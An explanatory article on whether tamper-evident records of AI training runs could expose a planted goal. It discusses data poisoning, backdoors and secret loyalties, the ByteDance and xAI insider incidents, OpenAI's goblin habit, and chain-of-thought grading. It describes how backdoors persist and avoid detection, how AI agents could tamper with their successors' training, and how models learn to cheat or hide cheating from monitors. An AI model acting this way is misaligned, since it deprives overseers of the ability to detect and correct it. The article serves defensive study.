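# Tamper-evident records of AI training runs and whether they can reveal a planted goal

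## What goes into a training run and how a goal could be planted in it

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs a training program, which feeds data to the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring it closer. A *training run* is one continuous process of this kind, with given data, code, settings and reward signals. Developers can keep a record of the datasets, code versions and settings used, and of the copies of the weights saved during the run, called *checkpoints*.

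Most uses of such a record are routine, like finding out why a run crashed, but it might also help with security. In *goal insertion*, somebody secretly changes the training so that the finished model pursues an aim its developer has not authorised. Could the developer find this change in the record, either during the run or after the model has done harm?

Examining the finished model is a poor substitute for examining what went into its training. In *AI Integrity*, a study of this threat from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast models with ordinary software, where a security tool can flag an altered line of code. *Poisoned data* (training examples that someone has placed in a dataset to produce behaviour the developer does not want) leaves no such line in the model, only learned behaviour mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

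### What each stage of training takes in

Training has three broad stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The run depends on the text, the order in which it arrives, the filters that removed some of it beforehand, and the code, including libraries that other people wrote as well as the developer's own. It also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which governs how large each adjustment to the weights is. *SPT* (2026), a study of training data for AI agents, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ when fine-tuning a small model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. A random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, determines the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, among other things.

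*Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests, using a far smaller dataset. It needs the same kinds of input, plus the checkpoint it starts from.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from scores instead of imitating answers. It attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and the software in which it takes place, such as a code repository with tests to pass, is an *environment*. A grader can be a short program that checks a sum, or it can be another model. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) used two model graders as baselines: a *reward model*, trained on preference data to score any answer, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which judged each rollout against a checklist. A grader rented over the internet is harder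 to record fully, because the developer can log its name and scores but doesn't have its weights.

Actual runs involve more stages and decisions than this outline. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a fully open model trained on AMD chips, lists six stages, with extra ones for refining the model between pre-training and fine-tuning, for longer texts, and for learning from preferences between answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on another openly documented model, describes several decisions made during reinforcement learning. Its developers ran two configurations side by side and used only the better one for the released models. They started from selected fine-tuned checkpoints, after 4,200 steps of long-text training for the smaller model and 2,700 for the larger. They also left out tool-use tasks because the servers hosting the tools could not keep up. These are ordinary engineering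 decisions, openly explained, but the datasets alone would not show which configuration or starting checkpoints the developers chose.

The starting checkpoint matters because later training does not necessarily remove the effects of earlier training. In a small test in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), two models went through the same 20 steps of reinforcement learning over 14 environments. One started about two points ahead on a programming benchmark because it had gone through an extra stage of training, and it stayed ahead throughout. This is weak evidence by itself, because the trait was benign and the test used a very short run and a single seed. The essay *a research agenda for secret loyalties* cites more direct evidence from experiments in which hidden behaviours persisted through safety training.

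### Backdoors, secret loyalties and accidents

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the standard case, in which the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour at training time. For example, a coding model might normally write sound code but insert a security flaw when its input contains a certain phrase.

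A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI model to advance the interests of a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, includes hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals. The loyalty is secret when nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users.

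The two categories overlap. In the research agenda, secret loyalties vary on two scales, which are how readily the loyalty activates (from a single password to a constant watch for openings) and how much latitude the model has in acting on it. At the narrow end of both, a secret loyalty is a backdoor with a beneficiary. Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties, but whether current methods could produce broad ones is an open question. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that the difference depends mostly on the model's capability, so the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one the disposition to scheme.

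"Authorised" needs careful definition when the culprit runs the company, because a chief executive may be able to get a change approved through every formal channel and still hide it from auditors and users. "Developer" is better read as the company acting under its own stated rules than as whoever has the power to give orders.

Models can also acquire hidden aims that nobody intended, which *how do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* distinguishes from deliberately inserted ones. The two may look alike from outside. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. With a deliberate insertion, however, somebody changed a file, a setting or a checkpoint at some moment, and a record could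 capture that act.

### Where a change could enter, and who could make it

Every input is a possible way in, though some are much more direct than others.

| Input | What a change there could do | Who could most plausibly make it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Teach the model to link a trigger to a behaviour, or tilt it towards a cause | Outsiders who publish text that the developer will collect; staff who assemble the data |
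| Order of the data | Alter which examples have the most effect, without editing any of them | Staff or AI agents who control how the run loads data |
| Filters | Let poison through, or discard examples that would have counteracted it | Staff on the data team; AI agents that do the filtering |
| Fine-tuning examples | Demonstrate the unwanted behaviour directly | Staff; outside data suppliers; to a lesser degree, users whose ratings feed back into training |
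| Code and libraries | Load extra data or adjust rewards while the named datasets stay clean | Engineers; AI coding agents; authors of outside libraries |
| Settings and seeds | Amplify a change made elsewhere, or weaken a safety stage | Anyone who can launch or configure a run |
| Reward models and graders | Reward the model for serving the hidden aim | Staff; executives who set the grading criteria; AI systems that act as graders |
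| Environments | Pose tasks in which serving the hidden aim earns the score | Staff; outside suppliers; AI agents that write environments |
| Starting checkpoint | Bring in a model that already has the goal | Outsiders who offer weights for download; anyone who can write to the developer's storage |

Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoning pre-training and post-training data as the main routes of attack. They distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its work, from *subversion*, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. They rank three kinds of subversion from easiest to hardest to detect: broad ideological bias, backdoors, and sophisticated secret loyalties. Broad bias is easiest because an evaluator need only keep asking about politics.

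An outsider who poisons pre-training data has the least control, because the poisoned documents may be filtered out or may have no effect if they get through. However, few are needed. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic jointly found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that the number of documents mattered rather than their share of the data. The models in that study had between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

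Banerjee and Aarne calculate what this would mean for a filter. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, 250 documents come to some 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. A model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, would take in 100 trillion tokens, of which the poison would be only 0.00029%. The calculation assumes that 250 documents suffice for a model several hundred times larger than any in the experiment, which is a considerable stretch. A backdoor is also simpler than a goal, and *secretly loyal ais threat vectors and mitigation strategies* doubts that an attacker who sees so little of the process could instil a sophisticated loyalty this way. But simple backdoors can do plenty of damage once models act on computers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained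 to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

Employees are better placed than outsiders to poison post-training data, because it mostly comes from private sources and tampering with it generally takes inside access. An attacker with that access can also read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks from the web and underestimate the threat from their own staff. In one respect, Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that ought to catch them.

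A state can act through more than one of these groups, since it can recruit an employee as well as poison web data. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They also list terrorist groups, which they expect to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money by stealing a model or demanding a ransom.

Banerjee and Aarne also list AI systems with their own aims, which might tamper with the training of their successors to pass those aims on. They judged that current models probably lacked the ability, but the opportunity to tamper has since grown. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. It also cites public evidence that AI agents at leading developers generate and filter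 pre-training data and supply reward signals. A misaligned agent doing this work could affect most of the items in the table.

Someone could also skip training and change the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne gave this low priority, arguing that zeroing weights or adding noise to them leaves clear marks, such as a sudden jump in the model's error compared with earlier checkpoints. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presents a subtler edit, a backdoor made by reprogramming dormant neurons, which rarely activate. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten of them was enough, and that the model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Advanced AI agents could spot the anomaly when asked to look, but reliable detection required comparison with the original weights. Microsoft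 has not seen attackers use the technique, but it weakens the case that direct edits are easy to catch and makes a trustworthy older copy of the weights much more valuable.

### Preventing, detecting and reconstructing

A developer can try to prevent tampering, for instance by requiring two people to approve any edit to a dataset, or try to detect it during the run, before the model ships. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad samples to see whether the filters still catch them. They also point out that a model is harder to check during training than afterward. A finished model is a fixed file, so anyone can compute its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compare it with the approved one. During training the weights change at every step, and there is no approved fingerprint to compare them with.

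Reconstruction begins once investigators know that something is wrong with a model. They work backwards to find which change caused the problem, who made that change, and which other models were trained on the same material. This can succeed even if nobody suspected anything when the change was made, but it cannot undo the harm and depends entirely on what the developer kept.

An ordinary log is weak evidence of what went into a training run. Whoever administers the machine can usually edit or delete the log file. Version histories for code are somewhat better, but Git, the usual tool, accepts whatever author name and date the person making a change supplies. It also lets people rewrite the history later, which others will notice only if they compare their own copies. Gaps in a log are ambiguous too, because logging often fails for innocent reasons. The training program also commonly writes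 its own log, so someone who alters the program to load an extra file can also alter it to leave that file out of the log. Locking the log against later edits would then preserve a record that was false from the start.

So whether a record can expose a planted goal depends on four separate questions.

1. **Was the change recorded?** A complete archive of datasets is no help if the change was in a grader's instructions or in the choice of checkpoint.
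2. **Could someone alter the record unseen?** A record is *tamper-evident* if later alteration can be detected, even where nothing prevents it. Signed, append-only logs aim at this.
3. **Does the record account for the released weights?** Banerjee and Aarne worry about a "model swap", in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the legitimate one. The record of the legitimate run would then be complete, honest and about the wrong model.
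4. **Would a reader recognise the harm?** Someone may have the offending data open on the screen and see nothing wrong with it.

The fourth may prove the hardest because better storage doesn't help with it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. They also cite backdoors that a model acquires by generalising, where neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data. The research agenda adds that an attacker could split the poison between pre-training and post-training so that each part looks harmless by itself. A reviewer who checks one stage at a time could then approve both.

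## Insider tampering at ByteDance and xAI

Two AI companies have said publicly that someone changed their systems without permission. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. In 2025, xAI twice blamed strange behaviour by its chatbot Grok on edits that nobody had properly approved. ByteDance accused its intern of disrupting training runs, and the edits at xAI changed Grok's written instructions but not its weights, so neither incident is a confirmed case of goal insertion. They are relevant here because both companies had to work out what had changed and who had changed it.

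### The intern at ByteDance

The public first heard of the case through rumours that spread in several WeChat groups on 18 October 2024 (Wu 2024). An intern had allegedly put destructive code into a leading company's training system, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that do the training) and causing tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance replied the next day that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to the English version printed by Futurism. It said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models. It also called the rumoured losses exaggerated, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

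In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance dated the interference to June and July 2024 and attributed it to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The intern, Tian Keyu, denied the accusation. According to a company insider cited in Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024), Tian blamed another intern and filed a police complaint alleging defamation.

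ByteDance then sued him. A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case on 25 November, as Xu (2024) reported in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode (2024) thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

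The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit his wages. ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) describes the judgment, which Bloomberg saw. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to ifeng's later *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the award alone which of at least three versions of events the court accepted.

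### Three versions of what happened

Tian gave his version of events on a podcast released on 12 October 2026. That afternoon, former teammates published a long technical report that contradicted him. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises the report.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March 2024 to 30 July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training tasks | Stopped or stalled another intern's program by hand, about five times | Made repeated covert changes, built to look like hardware faults and to avoid monitoring |
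| What suffered | A research project in the commercial technology team | One intern's jobs | An image-generation project, LlamaGen, and a video-generation project, Goku |

Tian now admits the core of the accusation, that he deliberately interfered with a colleague's runs, but he rejects the word "poisoning". The teammates' report gives one side's account, and Tian had not publicly answered its details when Huxiu wrote on 15 October. ifeng found that two of the report's three signatories were joint first authors on the Goku project. They were probably in a position to know what happened, but they are also the people whose work suffered.

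The right design for records depends heavily on which of these versions is true. On Tian's account, he stopped programs that were running but changed nothing that went into the training. A list of every dataset and code file would therefore have been the same before and after, and the evidence would have been in the machines' logs of who ran which command.

The teammates say that somebody altered the code. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous web page hostile to Tian, alleges that the changes were in places that Git did not track. The page is poor evidence against him, but the gap it describes is real. Version control tracks only the files that people add to it, and a training run also depends on installed libraries, which people usually don't add. A team could read its whole Git history, find nothing wrong and still be running altered code. Hashing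 the entire software environment at the start of each run, and comparing the result with the hash of an approved copy, would catch most edits of this kind.

According to ifeng, the teammates also say that Tian set up a model for colleagues to test as the product of his own large project, and that they later concluded it was PixArt, an image model already free to download. This accusation is unproven. If it is true, it was a small "model swap" of the kind Banerjee and Aarne worry about. Comparing the hash of the model on the test server with the hashes of the run's checkpoints would have exposed it.

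### How ByteDance found him

In every account that describes the discovery, people noticed problems before they knew of any tampering. Wu relays a report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that training became unstable and fell short of expectations, and that ByteDance's machine-learning team could not find the cause. ByteDance has not confirmed the report. The team's failure to find the cause is believable, because faulty hardware and ordinary bugs also disrupt training runs, and a team would normally suspect those first.

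ByteDance's statement gave the outcome of its investigation but did not explain how the company had identified the intern. The former teammates say that colleagues caught him in the act on 30 July and that scripts for the attacks were found in his personal directory. Tian agrees at least that the end was abrupt, and 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that he lost access to the company's systems soon after the discovery.

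If the teammates are right, the faults went on for about four and a half months, and the culprit was identified through an interruption and some files he had left behind. Someone who had stopped in May and deleted the scripts might well have escaped. ByteDance's own dates would make the delay two months at most, and Tian's about ten days.

Tian was also well placed to go unnoticed. He describes himself as the group's longest-serving intern, and Huxiu reports that LlamaGen kept some of its prepared training inputs on a server the whole group shared. Social-media posts relayed by Fortune (2024) allege that the culprit sat in meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless". The posts are unconfirmed, but an insider can easily end up on the team looking for him, where he would learn which records his colleagues were checking.

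Material from outside the company did little to settle the matter. On 18 October 2024, a recording in which the intern supposedly admitted to uploading malicious code appeared on an anonymous GitHub page, and a second page claiming that the audio was fake appeared the same day, as Chen noted. Logs signed and stored at the time would have been much harder to dispute.

### The edits to Grok's instructions

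A *system prompt* is text that a company places ahead of the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. Changing it involves no training. A change takes effect as soon as it is deployed, and restoring the old text undoes it.

In February 2025, X users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One of them, who posts as Wyatt Walls, shared screenshots, VentureBeat reported. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he told users that an employee had made it without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help, and that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In further replies collected by eWeek, he said that code reviewers had missed the change and that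 Musk was not involved.

The second edit was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt Grok used on X so that it gave a set answer on a political subject, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated after South Africa genocide*. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to people who had asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies continued publicly for several hours. xAI restored the earlier prompt and published an explanation within about two days. It called the edit an unauthorised modification that had circumvented its review process, but did not name the person responsible, as Neowin noted.

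The two review failures need different fixes. In February, the change seems to have gone to reviewers who did not object, so more attentive reviewers might have stopped it. In May, someone bypassed the reviewers, so more careful review would not have helped. To prevent that, the system that serves the prompt should reject any version without a recorded approval, whoever submits it.

xAI must have had some internal record in both cases. In February Babuschkin knew which employee had made the change by the time he explained it, and in May the company could give the time almost to the minute. Nobody outside can check either account, however. Platformer pointed out that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his deputies were meddling with its answers for political reasons. A company investigating its own staff cannot put that suspicion to rest by its word alone. A log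 that xAI's own managers could not alter, open to an outside auditor, would at least give somebody else a way to confirm who made the change.

### What xAI promised

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and add checks so that employees could not change them without review. It also promised a team on duty around the clock to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* also mentions a changelog. xAI made these promises in the week of the scandal, and they are not evidence of what it was still doing a year later.

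Fortune described Grok's prompts in February as open for users to review, but xAI only began posting them in May, as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. Before that, "open" seems to have meant that a determined user could get Grok to display its own prompt, which is an unreliable way to get an accurate copy. With an official file, outsiders can see what changed and when, and can keep copies in case xAI later rewrites the file's history.

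They still cannot tell whether the file on GitHub is the one that Grok is running. An employee who can change the live prompt without review can presumably do so without updating the public copy, which would leave no trace of the change in the public history. It is even harder to tell whether a training record matches the released weights, because a user may be able to get a chatbot to recite its instructions but cannot get it to list its training data.

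### Why a planted goal would be harder to catch

In all these incidents, people first noticed visible signs of a problem. At ByteDance, runs failed. At xAI, users read an odd instruction in February, and thousands of odd replies appeared publicly in May. Records helped explain the problems only after people had noticed them.

Someone planting a goal would try to avoid giving any such warning, and would probably leave less for a reader of the record to recognise. The February instruction was a single sentence of plain English whose problem was obvious to anyone who read it, but poisoned training examples need not contain a sentence like that.

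These incidents are also a poor guide to how often insiders tamper with models, because they became public only after someone noticed them. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but didn't confirm it until October, after rumours had spread, and might otherwise never have said anything. A company that discovered a planted goal in one of its models would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and it couldn't report one it had missed.

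## OpenAI's goblins: tracing an odd habit to a reward signal

OpenAI has been more open about a search through its own training records, perhaps because nobody had done anything wrong. Over several releases, its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) explains how the company traced the habit to a reward meant to make one of ChatGPT's optional personalities sound nerdy. The habit did little harm, but finding its source took the same kind of reconstruction that tracing a planted goal would require.

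### From a complaint to a reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. If "goblin" was rare before the launch, it could still be rare at 2.75 times that rate.

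The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, each with its own system prompt, and the "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt itself could explain some of this, since a model told to enjoy strangeness may mention goblins even without special training. But Nerdy dates from the GPT-5 period in mid-2025, according to Mint's *Explained*, so the prompt does not easily explain why mentions kept rising with later models.

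OpenAI therefore examined the reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding tool, it compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs from the same task. Comparing within a task prevents differences between tasks from skewing the result. For example, if a fantasy-writing task produced many goblins and high scores all round, while a tax question produced no goblins and low scores, pooling the two would make goblins appear to raise scores even if no grader rewarded them.

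The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit, tending to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The blogger andreea explains in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that even a slight preference can grow, because a favoured phrase turns up in more attempts and so gets more chances to earn a reward.

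This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses. The absolute increases could still differ greatly, since a rise from 1% to 3% with the prompt would be proportionally the same as a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

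Finally, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a person or a model must have looked at the words in context instead of just counting them.

### The records behind each step

OpenAI describes its comparisons but not its archive. A reader has to work out most of the records from what each comparison required.

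| Step | Record it needed | What OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|
| Count words across releases | Dated responses, or counts from them, labelled by model | The percentage rises, but not how it kept the responses |
| Compare personalities | A personality label on each response | The two shares, which imply such a label |
| Compare outputs within a task | Rollouts, each linked to its task | That it compared outputs from training |
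| Find the reward responsible | A separate score from each reward signal, or a saved grader that could score the rollouts again | That one signal stood out, but not whether it had stored the scores |
| Test for transfer | Samples from many points in training, with and without the prompt | That it tracked both rates, but not whether it sampled during the run or from checkpoints afterwards |
| Search the fine-tuning data | The full text of GPT-5.5's examples | That it searched them |
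| Show that old outputs carried the habit forward | A label on each example for the model and prompt that produced it | That reuse creates a feedback loop, but not that it traced individual examples |

A training program may add up several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for style, and learn from the total. If the developer keeps only the total, a small preference for goblins is hidden by much larger differences in the correctness reward. Saving the grader is a good substitute for saving the separate scores, but only if the developer saves the exact version used in the run.

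Outsiders, who had none of these records, learned much less. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests, run before OpenAI explained the habit, that tried to bring it out with simple prompts, ten tries for each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The piece took this as evidence against a cause in training on human feedback, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes brought the habit out. But Arena, a site that serves many chatbots to the public, had already confirmed that the habit was real by plotting the creature words in its own traffic.

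One outsider, the blogger Scott Alexander, came close. He suggested that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had amplified this preference. OpenAI's account involves a reward for a personality and doesn't mention raters, but he was right to suspect the feedback. Without the reward scores, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that his guess was closer than others, such as the idea that goblins gave the model a safe way to think about cheating.

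### How the goblins reached GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins. The model then produced more goblins in its rollouts, and developers used model-written rollouts as fine-tuning examples. The model learned to imitate those examples, including their verbal tics, which strengthened the habit in the next round of training. By then the habit no longer depended on the original reward, and deleting that reward would have left the goblins in the existing fine-tuning examples.

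OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of its data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Those fixes could not remove the habit from weights that had already learned it, and the public was using GPT-5.5 by late April. OpenAI could have delayed the model or trained it further to remove the goblins. Instead it gave GPT-5.5 an instruction in Codex, printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command for removing the instruction, for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free", which suggests that the habit was still in the weights.

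An independent experiment gives some support to the feedback loop. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of two small open models to mention goblins, using a different system prompt for each copy, and then tested each copy under the other prompts. They measured the gap between the goblin rate under the training prompt and the average rate under the others, so a large gap means that the habit stayed mostly under the training prompt. With a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so training in a distinctive persona did not by itself spread the habit very far.

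When the model had already had goblin training with no system prompt, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, averaged over three later training prompts. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since the first round had probably already taught the habit everywhere. But the earlier goblin training also made sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with users' wrong answers, spread more widely. Its gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

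This suggests that the reused examples may have mattered more than direct leakage from the Nerdy reward, at least if OpenAI used them without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not say whether it did. The comparison is loose because these small models learned to mention goblins by imitation, while OpenAI's model learned to through rewards. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a coding task with a faulty grader, cheating spread readily beyond the training prompt. The model cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Direct leakage could therefore have been enough to spread the goblin habit without the reused examples.

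### How strong the evidence is

Much of the published criticism concerns missing numbers. andreea points out that OpenAI gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals, and doesn't explain whether the reward came from human preferences, a model acting as judge or something else. OpenAI also doesn't say what share of the fine-tuning data was model-written. If the share was tiny, the feedback loop could hardly have had much effect.

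The 76.2% figure is also hard to interpret without the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with the reward favouring creature words in 16 of them. If the reward had no tendency either way, a result at least that lopsided in favour of creature words would occur by chance in about one in 75 audits. Because OpenAI was looking for whichever signal stood out, 21 datasets would provide fairly modest evidence. With several hundred, the evidence would be overwhelming.

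Even within a single task, the comparison has a problem, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

OpenAI also does not report retraining a model without the suspect reward, which would be the most direct check. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended habits that models learn from fine-tuning data, describes a similar check. It presents one tool for finding such habits and another for attributing them to particular data, then tests the attributions by changing the data. In one case, a model had learned to reject true statements. Removing examples in which the model rejected false statements reduced the problem, and so did adding examples in which it accepted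 true ones. Fully retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, but a shorter run from a saved checkpoint might have been enough to test whether the reward caused the goblin habit.

OpenAI shows that goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the Nerdy personality. This is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit, because Nerdy accounted for two thirds of the mentions and retiring it would have removed most of them whatever the cause. A better test would be a later model trained without the reward and on filtered data, but OpenAI gives no results for one.

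I think the investigation gives good evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged goblins, but weaker evidence that it was the main source of the goblins everywhere else.

### If somebody had been hiding the goblins

The habit was common and easy to search for by the word "goblin", users and employees kept reporting it, and nobody was trying to conceal the reward. Even so, about four months passed between the first count in November and the retirement of Nerdy in March. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the episode, argues that OpenAI found the habit only because it came down to a single noun, and that most leaked rewards would cause subtler changes, such as in how often a model uses its tools. The essay gives no data to support its guess that such leaks are common, but its point about detection is sound.

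A planted goal activated by a rare trigger would probably defeat the first steps of the goblin investigation. Analysts can't count a behaviour that nobody has described, and a secret password isn't a labelled setting like Nerdy, so they would have no obvious group of users to compare. If investigators caught the model misbehaving once, they could search past conversations for similar cases and look for what those had in common, but this would be much harder with five examples than with the thousands of goblin mentions.

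Comparing rewards within a task would work better, because it doesn't require a telltale word. Investigators could sort rollouts by any feature they can recognise, such as whether an answer favours a certain company, and check which reward signals scored those rollouts higher. They could also run the comparison on every reward signal before anyone complains, looking for features it was not meant to reward. But the method only works if the behaviour appears in the stored rollouts. There would be nothing to compare if a backdoor's trigger never came up during reinforcement learning, or if the goal was taught entirely through fine-tuning examples.

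The goblins were so noticeable because they spread to other prompts, and an attacker would also try to prevent that. Zhao and colleagues developed a training method that keeps a habit tied to its original prompt by penalising changes in the model's ordinary behaviour. They mainly wanted to stop bad habits from spreading, but they also tested the method on backdoors with four types of trigger. It reduced misbehaviour when the trigger was absent and left it about as common when the trigger was present. An insider who used a similar method would have a backdoor that was less likely to be discovered by accident.

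Searching the training data would be the least reliable step, because the poison may not be visible in the text. In subliminal learning, for instance, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait from it, even though the outputs show no sign of that trait.

Labels on reused outputs would be just as useful against a hidden goal as against goblins. If every fine-tuning example is labelled with the model that wrote it, a developer who discovers that one model is compromised can list every dataset containing its outputs, and every later model trained on those datasets, without having to recognise the harm in any particular example. The developer would still have to trust the labels, and an insider who could write to the dataset might be able to change them too.

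## Graders that read the chain of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic

The goblin habit was discovered because users could see it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each disclosed a training fault that users were unlikely to notice. Some of their graders had read the model's private reasoning, which both companies try to keep out of grading. OpenAI found its cases by running an automatic detector over earlier training runs, and a developer might search its archive for a planted goal in much the same way.

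### Why developers keep the reasoning away from graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Users may see only a summary of it, but developers read it, or have another model read it, to find out what the model intends. A coding model that is about to cheat may write that it can't fix the bug and will change the test instead, and a monitor can catch that sentence much more easily than the change itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes CoT monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

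If a grader also reads the sentence about the test and lowers the score, the model can earn a better score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader would have missed the cheating without that sentence, both changes raise the score equally, and training may strengthen either one. If training strengthens the second enough, the reasoning will contain no sign of cheating, whether or not the model cheats.

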